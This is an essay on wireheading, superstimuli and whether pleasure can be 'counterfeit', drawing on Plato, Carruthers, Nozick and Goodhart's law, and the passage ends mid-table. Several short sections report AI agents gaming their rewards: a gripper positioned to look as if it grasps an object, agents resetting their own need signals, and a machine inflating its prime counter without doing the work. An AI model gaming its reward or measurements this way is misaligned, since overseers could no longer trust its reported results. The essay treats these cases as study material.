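# Wireheading, Superstimuli and Counterfeit Value: When Pleasure Tracks No Real Good

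## What wireheading, superstimuli and counterfeit value mean

Wireheading means triggering pleasure or reward directly, without the things that normally cause it. The standard example is an electrode in the brain of a rat or a person. A superstimulus is an exaggerated or artificial input, such as a very sweet food, that triggers a stronger response than the natural object the response evolved for. Philosophers, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers discuss the two together because both seem to make a creature feel it has got something good when it hasn't. Some writers call the result counterfeit value, by analogy with forged money. Others deny that pleasure can be counterfeit, and much of the disagreement comes from how people use these words.

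### Four ways to taste something sweet

Sugar activates receptors on the tongue, and the brain produces a pleasant sensation of sweetness. For most of human history, that pleasure was a fair guide to what to eat. Ripe fruit is sweeter than unripe fruit and holds more usable energy, so people who sought out sweetness tended to find nourishing food.

When a candy bar replaces the fruit, the object itself is exaggerated. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* that a candy bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human taste evolved. The tongue still responds accurately to the large amount of sugar, but sweetness has lost its old connection to wholesome food.

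A zero-calorie sweetener, by contrast, imitates the object, because its molecules set off the same receptors as sugar. Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes on suffering and artificial minds, describes the neural network behind the taste of sugar as a very simple model of the world, too simple to distinguish a convincing sweetener from sugar. A person who reads the label has a better model and knows the drink contains no sugar, but enjoys it anyway.

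Wireheading in the strict sense triggers a pleasure signal directly, without even an imitation of the thing that normally causes it. For example, a surgeon might place an electrode somewhere along the taste pathway so that the patient tastes sweetness with no food in their mouth.

Finally, suppose a drug or an operation changes the brain, but not the food or the tongue, so that plain bread now gives as much pleasure as honey used to. This alters the evaluator. The receptors respond to bread exactly as before, but the brain weighs their response differently.

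The sensation could be the same in all these cases, yet it is far from obvious that something is wrong in all of them. A dieter who wants sweetness without calories gets exactly that from the sweetener, while a castaway living on it would starve. Altering the evaluator can also be harmless. Children who learn to like vegetables have undergone something similar, and nobody thinks their enjoyment is fake. So the fact that a feeling has been separated from its usual object does not by itself show that the feeling is counterfeit. We also need to know what the feeling was supposed to be for, or what the person wanted from it.

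### How the word spread

The word "wirehead" comes from laboratory research by way of science fiction. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace it to the work of James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s, in which rats with implanted electrodes compulsively stimulated their own brains. Larry Niven later wrote about a human doing the same in "The Organleggers", published in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and later retitled "Death by Ecstasy". In the story, a detective finds an old friend dead in an armchair, starved and grinning. As SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) recounts, the dead man had a "droud", an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centres, and people hooked on one are called "current" addicts.

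Niven usually gets the credit for both the word and the idea, but he may not have introduced them together. In a message-board thread titled *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who had skimmed the 1969 story found "current addiction" but not "wirehead", which they found in Niven's "The Defenseless Dead", from 1973. The date remains uncertain because it rests on one reader's skim. Computer hackers later used the word for people who tinker with hardware, a sense unrelated to pleasure. They probably took it from the same science-fiction slang, according to the Jargon File's *wirehead* entry.

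The term later took on the much wider meaning that concerns philosophers. The *Wireheading* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines it narrowly as artificial stimulation of the brain to produce pleasure, usually with electric current. The page's broad sense covers any method that maximises a good feeling directly "but that fails to realize what we value", including cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling. Tomasik reports a friend's suggestion that society as a whole is drifting towards wireheading, with junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control. Simulated lives also fit the broad sense. The best-known example is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they choose while they float in a tank.

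By this point, the word "wireheading" has been stretched to cover all four ways to taste something sweet. A gambler's pleasure comes through the eyes and ears from real events at a table, not from an electrode in the head. Anyone who calls it wireheading is making a claim about its worth, whereas "the patient has an electrode in the taste pathway" is a plain description.

Artificial intelligence researchers have kept closer to the original mechanism. Many artificial agents learn by trial and error to increase a reward signal, a number that their designers attach to the behaviour they want. Africa and Ting say that an agent wireheads when it manipulates the process that measures its reward. They treat this as a special case of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward without doing the intended task. Their example of ordinary reward hacking is a robotic gripper that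 learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) draws a similar distinction using an agent that receives reward for relieving simulated needs. The agent can repeatedly drop a key and pick it up again, because each pick-up relieves a need. Metoyer calls this farming. If the designer also provides an action that resets the needs, the agent can take that action instead, which is wireheading. The farming agent resembles the candy eater, who still has to eat actual sugar, while the agent that resets its needs is closer to the patient with the electrode.

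### Proxies and targets

An animal that eats when it is hungry usually does itself good, and Metoyer remarks that biological drives are tuned to work this way. But eating when hungry does not always help. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something else, the target, and is reliable only under some conditions. Sweetness is a proxy whose target is presumably nourishment.

An invented example shows how a good proxy can fail. Let *s* be the grams of sugar in 100 grams of food, and suppose the food's value to the eater is *V* = *s* − *s*²/40. Among wild fruits with *s* between 5 and 15, *V* rises from about 4.4 to about 9.4, so a forager who takes the sweetest fruit on offer gets the most valuable one. But *V* peaks at *s* = 20 and then falls, reaching −30 for a candy with *s* = 60. In a shop where that candy is the sweetest item, the same rule picks the worst one, and a forager who had only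 ever seen wild fruit would have had little reason to expect this.

Let *M* be the proxy and *V* the target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a positive correlation between *M* and *V* in some reference set of situations does not establish that the course of action with the highest expected *M* also has the highest expected *V*. The correlation summarises situations like those in the reference set, but someone who tries to maximise *M* will look for situations unlike them, because those have the most extreme scores.

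This is the idea behind Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known form, that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it.

Taken literally, the slogan is too strong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that not every proxy turns harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always hurt the target. The outcome depends partly on the proxy's errors, meaning the discrepancies between its score and the true goal. In the results discussed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the most important factor is how often very large errors occur compared with very large values of the goal. As large errors become more common, the correlation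 between proxy and goal among the highest scorers falls towards zero, and selecting for an even higher score achieves nothing. In the worst case the correlation turns negative and further selection does damage. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of probability distributions, but it describes the candy bar example well enough.

The optimiser's power also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a proxy specified with modest information can still be useful to a sufficiently limited agent, but that a sufficiently capable agent maximising the same proxy causes catastrophe. Foragers were weak optimisers of sweetness because they could choose only among the fruits that grew nearby. A food company can search through recipes, and Yudkowsky argues that competition keeps the search going. Each maker gains by being a little more tempting than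 its rivals, and no equally strong incentive pushes the product towards health, because "we can't taste healthfulness". Customers also can't easily leave this environment. The Harvard Gazette's *playing on our instincts* (2010), an article on the psychologist Deirdre Barrett, observes that a laboratory animal that escapes into the wild goes back to natural stimuli, whereas people live in surroundings of their own making.

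The electrode fits this account less neatly because it produces the sensation without any food, rather than by pushing the proxy to an extreme where it diverges from the target. The current could be quite weak, and the sensation no stronger than that of eating an ordinary pear.

### Heinisch's definition and its missing part

Anja Heinisch, writing on the forum LessWrong in 2012, offered a definition meant to cover all these cases. It assumes an agent that uses a model of the world to predict the outcomes of its possible actions, then takes the one whose outcome scores highest under its utility function. Calculating an outcome's true utility takes a lot of computation, so the agent uses a substitute that correlates reasonably well with it. On Heinisch's definition, an agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits some gap between its true utility, judged against reality, and its substitute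 utility, judged against its model of reality. It wireheads *itself* if it deliberately creates or looks for such gaps.

One merit of the definition is that it can apply to both a heroin user and a computer program, since it does not mention wires, pleasure or brains. Another is that the word "systematically" excludes honest mistakes, so someone who once confuses a sweetener with sugar is not a wirehead. Heinisch also saw that a practical program could wirehead in at least two ways, because it must store both its utility function and its picture of the world in memory, and it might tamper with either. Changing the utility function alters the evaluator, while changing the picture of the world is more like the sweetener, because it imitates the object, though on a much larger scale.

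The difficulty is deciding what counts as "true utility". A reader commenting on Heinisch's essay argued that nearly everyone is already a wirehead by this standard, since people drink diet soda and use contraception. Heinisch answered that this holds only for people who consider genetic fitness their true utility function. Hardly anyone does, and Tomasik says outright that spreading his genes is not the purpose of his life. Natural selection explains why sugar tastes good, but that does not mean a person who enjoys a diet soda has been cheated of anything.

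A harder case in the same discussion was someone who wants nothing in life except pleasure and has an electrode implanted to get it. By Heinisch's definition this person is not wireheaded, though the reader who had raised diet soda thought any reasonable definition should count a person with a pleasure-giving wire in the brain as a wirehead. The result is awkward, but it follows from the definition because the pleasure is itself part of reality. If pleasure is all that counts, the score judged against reality agrees with the score judged against the person's own model, and there is no gap to exploit.

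One might define a machine's true utility as whatever its designers intended. Yudkowsky replied to Heinisch that an artificial agent that seizes its own reward does exactly what its definition specifies and falls short only of its programmers' ideals. In humans, he thought, the conflict is internal, and the part of a person that wants simple pleasure wins out over the parts that want things in the outside world. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the losing parts should count as the true ones.

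So anyone who applies the definition must first decide what is good for the agent, which is disputed. The Alignment Forum's broad sense has the same problem, since it relies on "what we value". Three answers dominate the debate. The first is that pleasure signals that something good has happened, and the signal can be false. The second is that value lies in the world, for instance in knowledge or friendship, rather than in the feeling, so a person could feel wonderful and have very little. The third, held by hedonists, is that pleasure is itself the good, so it cannot be fake, whatever caused it. A hedonist can still object to the death of Niven's addict, but only because the addict lost the pleasures of a longer life or because other people grieved.

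These are positions about value, and no experiment will refute any of them outright. They do lean on factual claims, however, and on several of these their defenders part ways:

- Does stimulating the brain, with current or with drugs, produce pleasure or only a craving for more? The Alignment Forum page concedes that there is some evidence for craving alone. If that is right, the rats and the addicts were never examples of false pleasure, and a hedonist has no reason to defend what happened to them.
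- Does pleasure in ordinary life track anything in the body or the world closely enough to count as a signal of it?
- Do superstimuli succeed because they exploit evolved preferences, or do people choose them for duller reasons such as price and convenience?
- When people turn down a simulated life, is it because they care about reality, or because they would rather keep the life they already have?
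- Which artificial agents seize their own reward when they get the chance? An agent that understood how to do so and still declined, because its goals concerned the outside world, would at least show that an evaluator can aim at something beyond its own signal.

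## The view that pleasure is a signal of value and can be false

A parent tastes the milk before filling a baby's bottle to check that it is safe. A sour taste is evidence that the milk has gone off, and a pleasant one is evidence that it hasn't. People who think of pleasure as a signal of value hold that all pleasure is a bit like this. It usually goes with something good, so it makes sense to follow it, but it can mislead. The smoke from a stage machine is real, but someone who flees the theatre because of it has made a mistake. People who hold this view can accept that the candy eater and the wirehead feel something. They object that the good that normally goes with the feeling is missing.

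### Plato's cook and Plato's gold

The idea is at least as old as Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925). Socrates says there that many people seem to be in good physical condition when only a doctor or an athletic trainer could see that they are not. He adds that some practices produce only the appearance of good condition. Self-adornment gives a body borrowed beauty instead of the fitness that gymnastics produces. Cookery aims at pleasure rather than the body's good, which is the aim of medicine, yet it passes for knowledge of which foods are best. Socrates says that "the doctor would starve to death" if he and a cook had to argue before a jury of boys about which of them understood food.

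The boys really do enjoy the pastry, but they wrongly conclude that the cook knows what is good for them. Plato has Socrates add that if the body judged by its own gratification, without the soul, nobody could tell medicine from a tasty dish. Someone with only one way of evaluating food cannot tell when that method is wrong. The boys need another way to check, such as a doctor's advice or a week of stomach ache.

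In the *Gorgias*, a real pleasure leads people to a false belief. Plato's *Philebus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925) makes the bolder claim that the pleasure itself can be false. Socrates' opponent Protarchus grants that opinions can be false but says, as most people still would, that "nobody would ever call the actual pleasure false". Socrates replies that someone with a false opinion really does have an opinion, and someone who is pleased about something that isn't so really is pleased. Since an opinion can be both real and false, Protarchus needs some difference between opinions and pleasures, other than the pleasure's being real, to show that a pleasure can't be false.

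In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates tries to show that pleasures can be false, just as opinions can. He compares the soul to a book with two workmen in it. A writer records opinions, as when a man sees a shape beside a rock under a tree and correctly thinks it is a person, or wrongly thinks it is a figure made by shepherds. A painter then illustrates what the writer has written. Much of the book concerns the future, because people are always full of hopes. A man often pictures himself coming into a great deal of gold and enjoying himself immensely, and he takes pleasure in the picture now. If the gold never arrives, the picture was false, and Socrates concludes that the pleasure was false too.

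Protarchus gives in here, perhaps too quickly. He could have said that only the picture is false, and that the pleasure is a real feeling it caused. Matthew Strohl's unpublished paper *A Unified Interpretation of the Varieties of False Pleasure in Plato's Philebus* answers this objection by reading Plato as holding that vividly imagining the gold *is* the pleasure. If the imagining represents the gold as on its way, so does the pleasure, and the pleasure is false because the gold won't come.

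That defends the argument for hopes, but a person sucking a sweet need not be hoping for anything. Socrates gives other cases. He says that pleasures, like objects at a distance, look larger or smaller than they are, particularly beside a pain, and that the apparent surplus is unreal. He says some people think they feel pleasure whenever they are not in pain, and compares this to mistaking something that is neither gold nor silver for one of them. He also discusses mixtures of pleasure and pain, such as scratching an itch. Scholars disagree about whether all of these are false in the same strict sense. Mistaking the absence of pain for pleasure looks like a false opinion *about* pleasure, and Strohl does not count it as a false pleasure. On this reading, Plato's main target is intense bodily pleasure mixed with pain, and the man who hopes for gold is an easier case that prepares for it.

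The view also needs to explain why falsity would make a pleasure bad. In Plato's dialogue, Socrates suggests that falsity is the only thing that makes pleasures bad. Protarchus immediately disagrees, saying that people call pleasures bad because of some other great evil that comes with them. Protarchus's explanation seems better. If a drinker's pleasure is bad, the obvious reason is that drinking damages the liver, and it would do just as much damage if the pleasure were true.

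### Can a taste be mistaken?

The account of the man with his gold can extend to a patient with an electrode only if pleasures can be about something even when the person believes nothing in particular. Some philosophers of mind think pleasures are like this because of the nature of valence.

The theory grew out of work on pain. Philosophers commonly separate a pain's unpleasantness from its sensory part, which locates damage in a part of the body, such as the left knee. In 2011 Brian Cutter and Michael Tye proposed that the unpleasantness represents the damage as bad for the person. A phantom pain in a missing foot would then be wrong about both the damage and its badness, since there is no damage there.

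In *On Valence*, Peter Carruthers (2023) extends the idea to every pleasant or unpleasant state. On this theory, evaluativism, valence is a rough, wordless measure of how much something helps or harms survival and reproduction (its adaptive value). Carruthers compares it with the approximate number sense, which lets people and many animals see without counting that one heap has more items than another.

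The argument starts with the brain systems that appraise things. They respond to what psychologists call primary reinforcers, such as eating when hungry or signs of admiration from other people, and to anything that experience has linked with these. Natural selection has fixed the value of primary reinforcers, so the valence these appraisals produce generally rises and falls with adaptive value. Brains use valence to choose between options and to learn from results, which helps an animal only because of that correlation. Carruthers combines this account with a widely held theory of representation, on which a state represents whatever it carries information about, provided that carrying this information explains why the brain uses the state as it does. On this theory, valence represents adaptive value and can therefore misrepresent it. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a post about a 2025 book, Carruthers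 accordingly holds that pleasure has correctness conditions, as a belief does.

In one of Carruthers's examples, someone who wakes up vomiting after eating chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks. The disgust is accurate if the salad caused the illness. But if the person instead caught a stomach virus from a colleague, the disgust represents harmless chicken as harmful, and may continue to do so after the person learns about the virus. Pleasure can also be inaccurate. People who expect a wine to taste good enjoy it more, but their expectations do not change what it does to their bodies. If two otherwise similar drinkers enjoy the same wine to different degrees, at least one of their pleasures is inaccurate.

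Such errors can spread through learning. When something is more pleasant than expected, the brain raises the value it has stored for that kind of thing. Suppose, for illustration, that each experience closes a tenth of the gap between the stored value and the pleasure. If a drink has a stored value of 2 and gives a pleasure of 10, the stored value rises to 2.8 after one drink and to about 7.2 after ten. If the drink is harmful, with an adaptive value of −3, each drink makes the stored value less accurate, because the brain compares the pleasure it gets only with the pleasure it expected. The boys in the *Gorgias* were in much the same position, since they judged food by how pleasant it was. Only a separate signal, such as nausea the next morning, can reverse the process.

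Carruthers's theory therefore allows for false pleasure without false belief. But the theory is about what pleasure represents, and it does not by itself imply that people ought to care about adaptive value. Pleasure in Carruthers's sense need not be conscious, since it includes the reward signals that reach the brain from sugar and fat in the gut. Few people would say that these signals make their lives go better or worse.

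### Pleasure as a command

Other philosophers deny that pleasure describes anything. Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, begin with two sentences, "Ben is closing the door" and "Ben, close the door!" Only the first can be true or false, because the second is a command. They argue that an experience is pleasant because its content is a command to get more of that same experience, and unpleasant because its content is a command to get less of it.

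Their main reason is that pleasure and pain motivate people without the help of a separate desire. The sight of a red apple moves someone to reach for it only if they want an apple, whereas "because it feels bad" completely explains why someone wants a toothache to stop. If their view is right, no pleasure is ever false, and a rat that presses a lever for another burst of current is doing exactly what its pleasure motivates it to do.

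The two sides have argued mostly through cases. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, imagines villagers applauding a saint who saved them from bandits. The saint is proud, so her actions appear good to her, but the pride feels unpleasant because a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers replies that she makes two appraisals, a favourable one of what she did and a very unfavourable one of her own pride. Barlassina had anticipated something like this and objected that the saint would then have mixed feelings, whereas she feels no pleasure at all. The disagreement seems hard to settle because the saint is imaginary.

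Emotion Researcher's *Valence* gives a more familiar case. Someone bites a hot pepper and runs to the fridge for milk, knowing that nothing has damaged their mouth. Barlassina infers that the unpleasantness cannot be an evaluation of the mouth as damaged, because a person who knew the evaluation to be false would not act on it. This is not convincing, because a perception can still look true to people, and affect what they do, after they have stopped believing it. Plenty of people refuse to step onto a tower's glass floor even though they know it will hold them.

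Carruthers has some evidence against the view that unpleasantness is a command to have less of an experience. If it were, people would turn away from a gruesome accident at once, but they notoriously stare. Neuroscientists also find valence mainly in networks that involve the orbitofrontal cortex, which they think registers how valuable outcomes are. If valence were a command, we would expect to find it nearer to the regions that plan movement.

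In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) propose a general test for whether a mental state describes or commands. They count a state as a description if it reduces uncertainty about the world more than uncertainty about behaviour, and as a command if the reverse is true. Someone who knew only that an animal was looking at a tree could say a good deal about its surroundings but little about what it would do next. Someone who knew only that the animal was enjoying itself could guess that it would carry on, but not whether it was eating, playing or getting warm. They present the test as fallible evidence, and allow that a state equally informative about the world and behaviour both describes and commands.

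If pleasure is a description as well as a command, it can be false, so anyone who denies that pleasure can be false needs the stronger claim that it is only a command. Even then, some pleasure might still be counterfeit. A command to retreat is neither true nor false, but it is forged if the general never gave it, and soldiers who obey it have been tricked. Someone who thinks pleasures are commands could likewise call the pleasure produced by an electrode forged, as long as there is some proper authority for pleasures to come from.

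### Drugs as false news of fitness

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge had already applied the signal view to drugs in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (Nesse and Berridge, 1997). They point out that pure drugs, and direct ways of taking them, are new in evolutionary terms. Such drugs bypass the systems that process information about the world and act directly on old brain mechanisms for emotion and behaviour. A drug that produces good feelings gives "a false signal of a fitness benefit", so the brain reacts as though the user had found food or a mate.

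Nesse and Berridge apply the same reasoning to drugs that block bad feelings, which can weaken useful defences. They add that these drugs are often still safe. We would expect this if anxiety works like a smoke alarm, because disabling an alarm does no harm on most nights, when there is no fire.

They also say that the false signal takes over both liking and wanting, and that people may keep using drugs that no longer please them, in which case there is no pleasure that could be false. How often drugs and electrodes produce wanting without liking is a question for laboratory evidence. If it is common, the signal view has fewer false pleasures to explain.

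The account's weak point is its claim that psychoactive drugs are new, which assumes that the human past was free of them. Sullivan and Hagen (2002) argue that they were abundant. Hagen and Tushingham say that the idea that drugs hijack the brain's reward system is widely accepted but that nobody has tested it empirically. By their estimate, our ancestors began encountering strong psychoactive substances hundreds of millions of years ago. If so, natural selection had plenty of time to adjust how brains respond, and some of the pleasure may not be an error. Müller and Schumann (2011), in *Drugs as instruments*, propose a framework for non-addictive drug use in which people take drugs as tools. A nurse who drinks coffee to stay awake on a night shift gets the alertness that the coffee seemed to offer.

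Refined heroin and the hypodermic needle are still recent inventions. "False signal of a fitness benefit" fairly describes an injection of heroin, but it is much more doubtful as a description of chewing a leaf.

### The forged banknote

The comparison with money comes from writers on artificial intelligence. The phrase "counterfeit utility" goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), which argues that almost all self-improving systems would protect their measures of utility from corruption. Tim Tyler's essay *The Wirehead Problem* illustrates why with a machine that is meant to find prime numbers and has a counter recording how many it has found. A wireheading machine would raise the counter without testing any numbers, whereas a machine whose goal was to find primes would treat a tampered counter as a loss.

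Tyler compares this with ordinary crime. Society uses money to motivate productive work, but bank robbers and counterfeiters try to get the money without doing the work. People also forge products, reputations, qualifications and citizenship. Roman Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) gives a similar list, citing Omohundro: forged currency, cheating in exams, paid-for product reviews, imitation brand goods, and sex that cannot lead to children. Yampolskiy says that in all these cases people get the reward without the productive behaviour.

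Laid out term by term, the comparison looks like this:

| | Banknote | Exam grade | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The note | The grade | The pleasant feeling |
| Issuer | A central bank | The school | Natural selection, perhaps |
| Backing | Whatever sellers will give for it | Knowledge of the subject | Nourishment, safety, company |
| Forger | A criminal with a press | A student who copies | A drug maker, a confectioner, or the person who feels it |
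| Detection | Watermarks, police | Invigilators, a later job | A doctor, a food label, feeling ill afterwards |
| Dilution | Prices rise | Employers stop trusting grades | Pleasure becomes worse evidence |

Forged notes dilute a currency by adding to the money in circulation without adding any goods, so real notes buy less. Pleasure can be diluted in a similar way, by becoming weaker evidence of value. Suppose a person enjoys 100 foods, 90 of which are nourishing. A sweet shop then opens and adds another 100 foods that the person enjoys, of which 10 are nourishing. Now only half the foods the person enjoys are nourishing, so the pleasure of eating a pear is weaker evidence that the pear is nourishing, even though the pear has not changed.

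The comparison with forged money is useful up to this point, but it fails on the question of who is harmed. A perfect forgery buys as much as a real note, so the forger gains. The loss falls on whoever is holding the note when a bank rejects it, or else is spread thinly across everyone who holds money. Yampolskiy accepts something similar for wireheading. He reports the economic objection that wireheads contribute nothing and often do harm, and he thinks it would no longer apply if machines could supply almost unlimited wealth. But Plato objected that the pastry is bad for the boys who eat it, and the comparison with forged money does not support that objection.

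Pleasure also differs from money in that money is worth having only for what it buys, while people do not exchange their pleasures for other things. A hedonist will say that pleasure is good in itself, not a token for some other good. David Pearce's remark that nerve pain is just as bad even though it signals nothing supports this reply.

Backing raises a different problem, because modern money can't be redeemed for gold at a central bank and is backed only by people's acceptance of it. A forged note can therefore have exactly the same backing as a genuine one and differ only in who printed it. Forgery is a matter of origin, but the signal view is meant to be about accuracy, which can vary independently of origin. Suppose an illness has destroyed a woman's sense of taste, and surgeons fit an implant that gives her a burst of pleasure whenever she swallows nourishing food. Her pleasure has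 an artificial origin but is an excellent guide to what nourishes her. A child who enjoys sweet, poisonous berries is misled by a natural pleasure. Anyone who worries about false signals should worry about the berries too, and should object to the usual electrode because it gives pleasure whether or not anything good has happened, not because it involves a wire.

A central bank can also identify its own notes, but it is much less clear who or what could identify genuine pleasures. Plato could appeal to the gods, since Socrates gets Protarchus to agree that good men's hopes are mostly true because the gods are their friends. Modern writers tend to give natural selection that role, which creates difficulties.

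### Contraception, novels and adopted children

Yampolskiy's list includes couples who use contraception, alongside counterfeiters and exam cheats. The reasoning is that sexual pleasure evolved because sex led to children, so a couple who use contraception get a reward they have not earned. Yampolskiy also counts books and films as "delusion boxes", because they imitate desirable states of the world. By the same reasoning, adoption could go on the list, since parents' delight in small children presumably evolved because the children around them usually carried their genes, and an adopted child usually doesn't.

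Hardly anyone will accept that adoptive parents' joy in parenthood is counterfeit, so either the standard is wrong or it has been misapplied.

One way to avoid calling pleasure in sex with contraception false is to say that sexual pleasure may signal sex, not conception. This has some plausibility, because most sex without contraception does not lead to pregnancy either, so a signal of conception would have been false most of the time throughout human history. But the same reasoning applies to candy. If sweetness signals sugar, the pleasure of eating a candy bar is accurate, and only artificial sweeteners and the electrode produce false pleasure. The more closely the thing signaled is tied to whatever triggers the pleasure, the fewer pleasures are false. Carruthers holds that pleasure signals adaptive value, which is far removed from the trigger, so he has to say that pleasure in sex with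 contraception is inaccurate to whatever extent the value of sex lay in having children. That may well be true of what a brain state represents, but it would be absurd to criticize a couple on that basis.

The usual reply resembles Heinisch's about diet soda, and the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" summarizes it. People inherited their ancestors' likes and dislikes, not an aim of spreading their genes. The couple want pleasure and closeness without a baby, and they get what they want. Natural selection also isn't really an issuer. A central bank has policies, and people use its notes on the understanding that it stands behind them. They have no such understanding with selection, which is only the process by which some genes become more common than others.

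This seems right, and it answers the contraception objection. But it also undermines much of the case against drugs and candy, because a heroin user never aimed at fitness either. Nesse and Berridge may be right about why heroin feels good, but if a false signal of fitness is not a fault in the couple's pleasure, it can't by itself be a fault in the user's.

The signal view needs another standard, and the most promising is whether a pleasure misleads the person about something they rely on it to show. The man in the *Philebus* relies on his happy picture to show him his future, and it misleads him. The boys rely on the taste of pastry to tell them what is good for them. The castaway living on sweetener relies on its taste as a sign of food, while the dieter does not. Adoptive parents know whose child they have, and readers of novels know that the characters do not exist, so neither group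 is misled by what they feel. The pleasure of heroin would be false for some users and not for others. A man who takes the drug's warmth as a sign that his life is going well is wrong about his life, but if he wants only the warmth, his pleasure isn't false, however much the drug harms him later.

This standard avoids the absurd results, and it does not depend on whether valence is a description or a command. It applies less well to creatures that form no conclusions from what they feel. A rat may rely on pleasure, but only in the sense that its behaviour depends on it. Deciding what the rat's pleasure should indicate means returning to biology, and by a biological standard the pleasure adoptive parents take in their children again counts as false.

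The view also seems to make false pleasures too easy to correct. Suppose a lonely man discovers that all his friends are paid actors. His enjoyment of their company was false, because he took it to show that they liked him. He could correct this by finding new friends, or by ceasing to care whether the actors like him and then enjoying their company as before. In the second case his pleasure would no longer mislead him about anything, but many people would say that he was worse off than ever.

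## The view that value lies in the world and not in the feeling

The lonely man who stops caring whether his friends are actors is no longer wrong about anything, so false pleasure can't be what makes his life go badly. The simplest explanation is that he has no friends. Many philosophers think something similar about most of what matters in life. They hold that a good life depends at least partly on what a person really has and does, which can be missing even when the feeling is genuine. They can therefore accept that a wirehead's pleasure is real rather than counterfeit, and still object that the wirehead's life has hardly anything else in it.

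### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974) gives the best-known argument for this view in *The Experience Machine*. He asks readers to imagine that neuropsychologists could stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank so that the person felt as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. Inside, they think it is all really happening. Nobody has to stay out to look after other people, because everyone else can plug in too.

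Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind, which makes plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine confines its users to a world that people made, whereas many people want to stay open to a deeper reality. Nozick thinks this explains why arguments about psychoactive drugs are so heated, because critics see a drug as a small experience machine while enthusiasts see it as a way to reach the deeper reality that the machine shuts out.

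The wish for a deeper reality will not persuade people who don't expect to find one. The claim about character is also doubtful, because someone who runs into a simulated burning house, believing the fire is real, seems to have shown courage. Nozick later answered that people on the machine would probably not make real choices, but that depends on how the machine works.

Nozick then adds more machines to see whether they remove the reluctance. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any effect in the world that they would have produced themselves. Nozick finds these machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them, and suggests that people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

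In 1989, Nozick returned to the subject with an example without a machine. Few parents would wish their child a happy life in which critics secretly sneered at the child's art, a spouse hid a string of affairs, and the grandchildren only pretended to be loving. The person living this life wanted real admiration and love, and enjoyed what they received because they believed it was real, which is different from enjoying the belief itself.

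People in Nozick's tank think they have written a novel, but a wirehead may know that the pleasure comes from an electrode. Nozick's complaint about living in a delusion therefore applies to the tank but not necessarily to the electrode, though the complaint that the person isn't doing anything applies to both.

### The argument against hedonism

In its simplest form, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out, the argument goes like this:

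1. If hedonism were true, the vast majority of reasonable people would connect to Nozick's machine.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people would not connect to it.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

Premise 1 is the weak point. Hedonism is a claim about what is good for people, and reasonable people often fail to choose what is good for them. Some put off going to the dentist for years. A hedonist can say that refusing the machine is the same kind of mistake.

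A better version treats the refusals as evidence that needs explaining. Weijers and Nicholls supply its first three steps, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the inference that completes it:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better from the inside than life in reality.
2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality.
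3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why reality matters to so many people for its own sake is that it really is good in itself for a person.
5. Therefore, pleasure is not the only thing that is good in itself for a person, and hedonism is false.

Premise 1 is part of the story. A survey can check premise 2. Premise 3 fails if people refuse for some other reason, such as a dislike of change, and hedonists have proposed several such reasons. Premise 4 moves from what people value to what is valuable, and it is the hardest to test. The encyclopedia points out that most people value wealth, but that this doesn't make it wrong not to value it.

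Some philosophers ask which life is better instead of which one people would choose. In 2006 Roger Crisp compared two lives that feel exactly alike. One person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and loves other people. The other has the same experiences inside a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, so anyone who thinks the novelist's life is better for the novelist has to reject it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the real novelist also benefits the world, and that readers may be responding to this moral difference instead of judging which life is better for the person living it. The worry is fair, but it has less force if the real life benefits nobody, like that of a hermit who proves theorems and burns the pages.

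### What is missing from a wirehead's life

People who reject hedonism need another account of what makes a life go well. According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are actually satisfied. Merely believing that you have written a novel does not satisfy a desire to write one. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them.

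People often run these together, because most people do want knowledge and friends. Nozick separated them in 1989, insisting that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it" and that its importance is the reason people desire it. The two theories disagree about anyone whose desires are unusual:

| Person | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the tank who wanted to write a novel | Has not got what they wanted, and doesn't know it | Has achieved nothing |
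| A wirehead who only ever wanted pleasure | Lacks nothing | Lacks friends, knowledge and achievement |
| The lonely man who no longer cares whether the actors like him | Has what he now wants | Has no friends |

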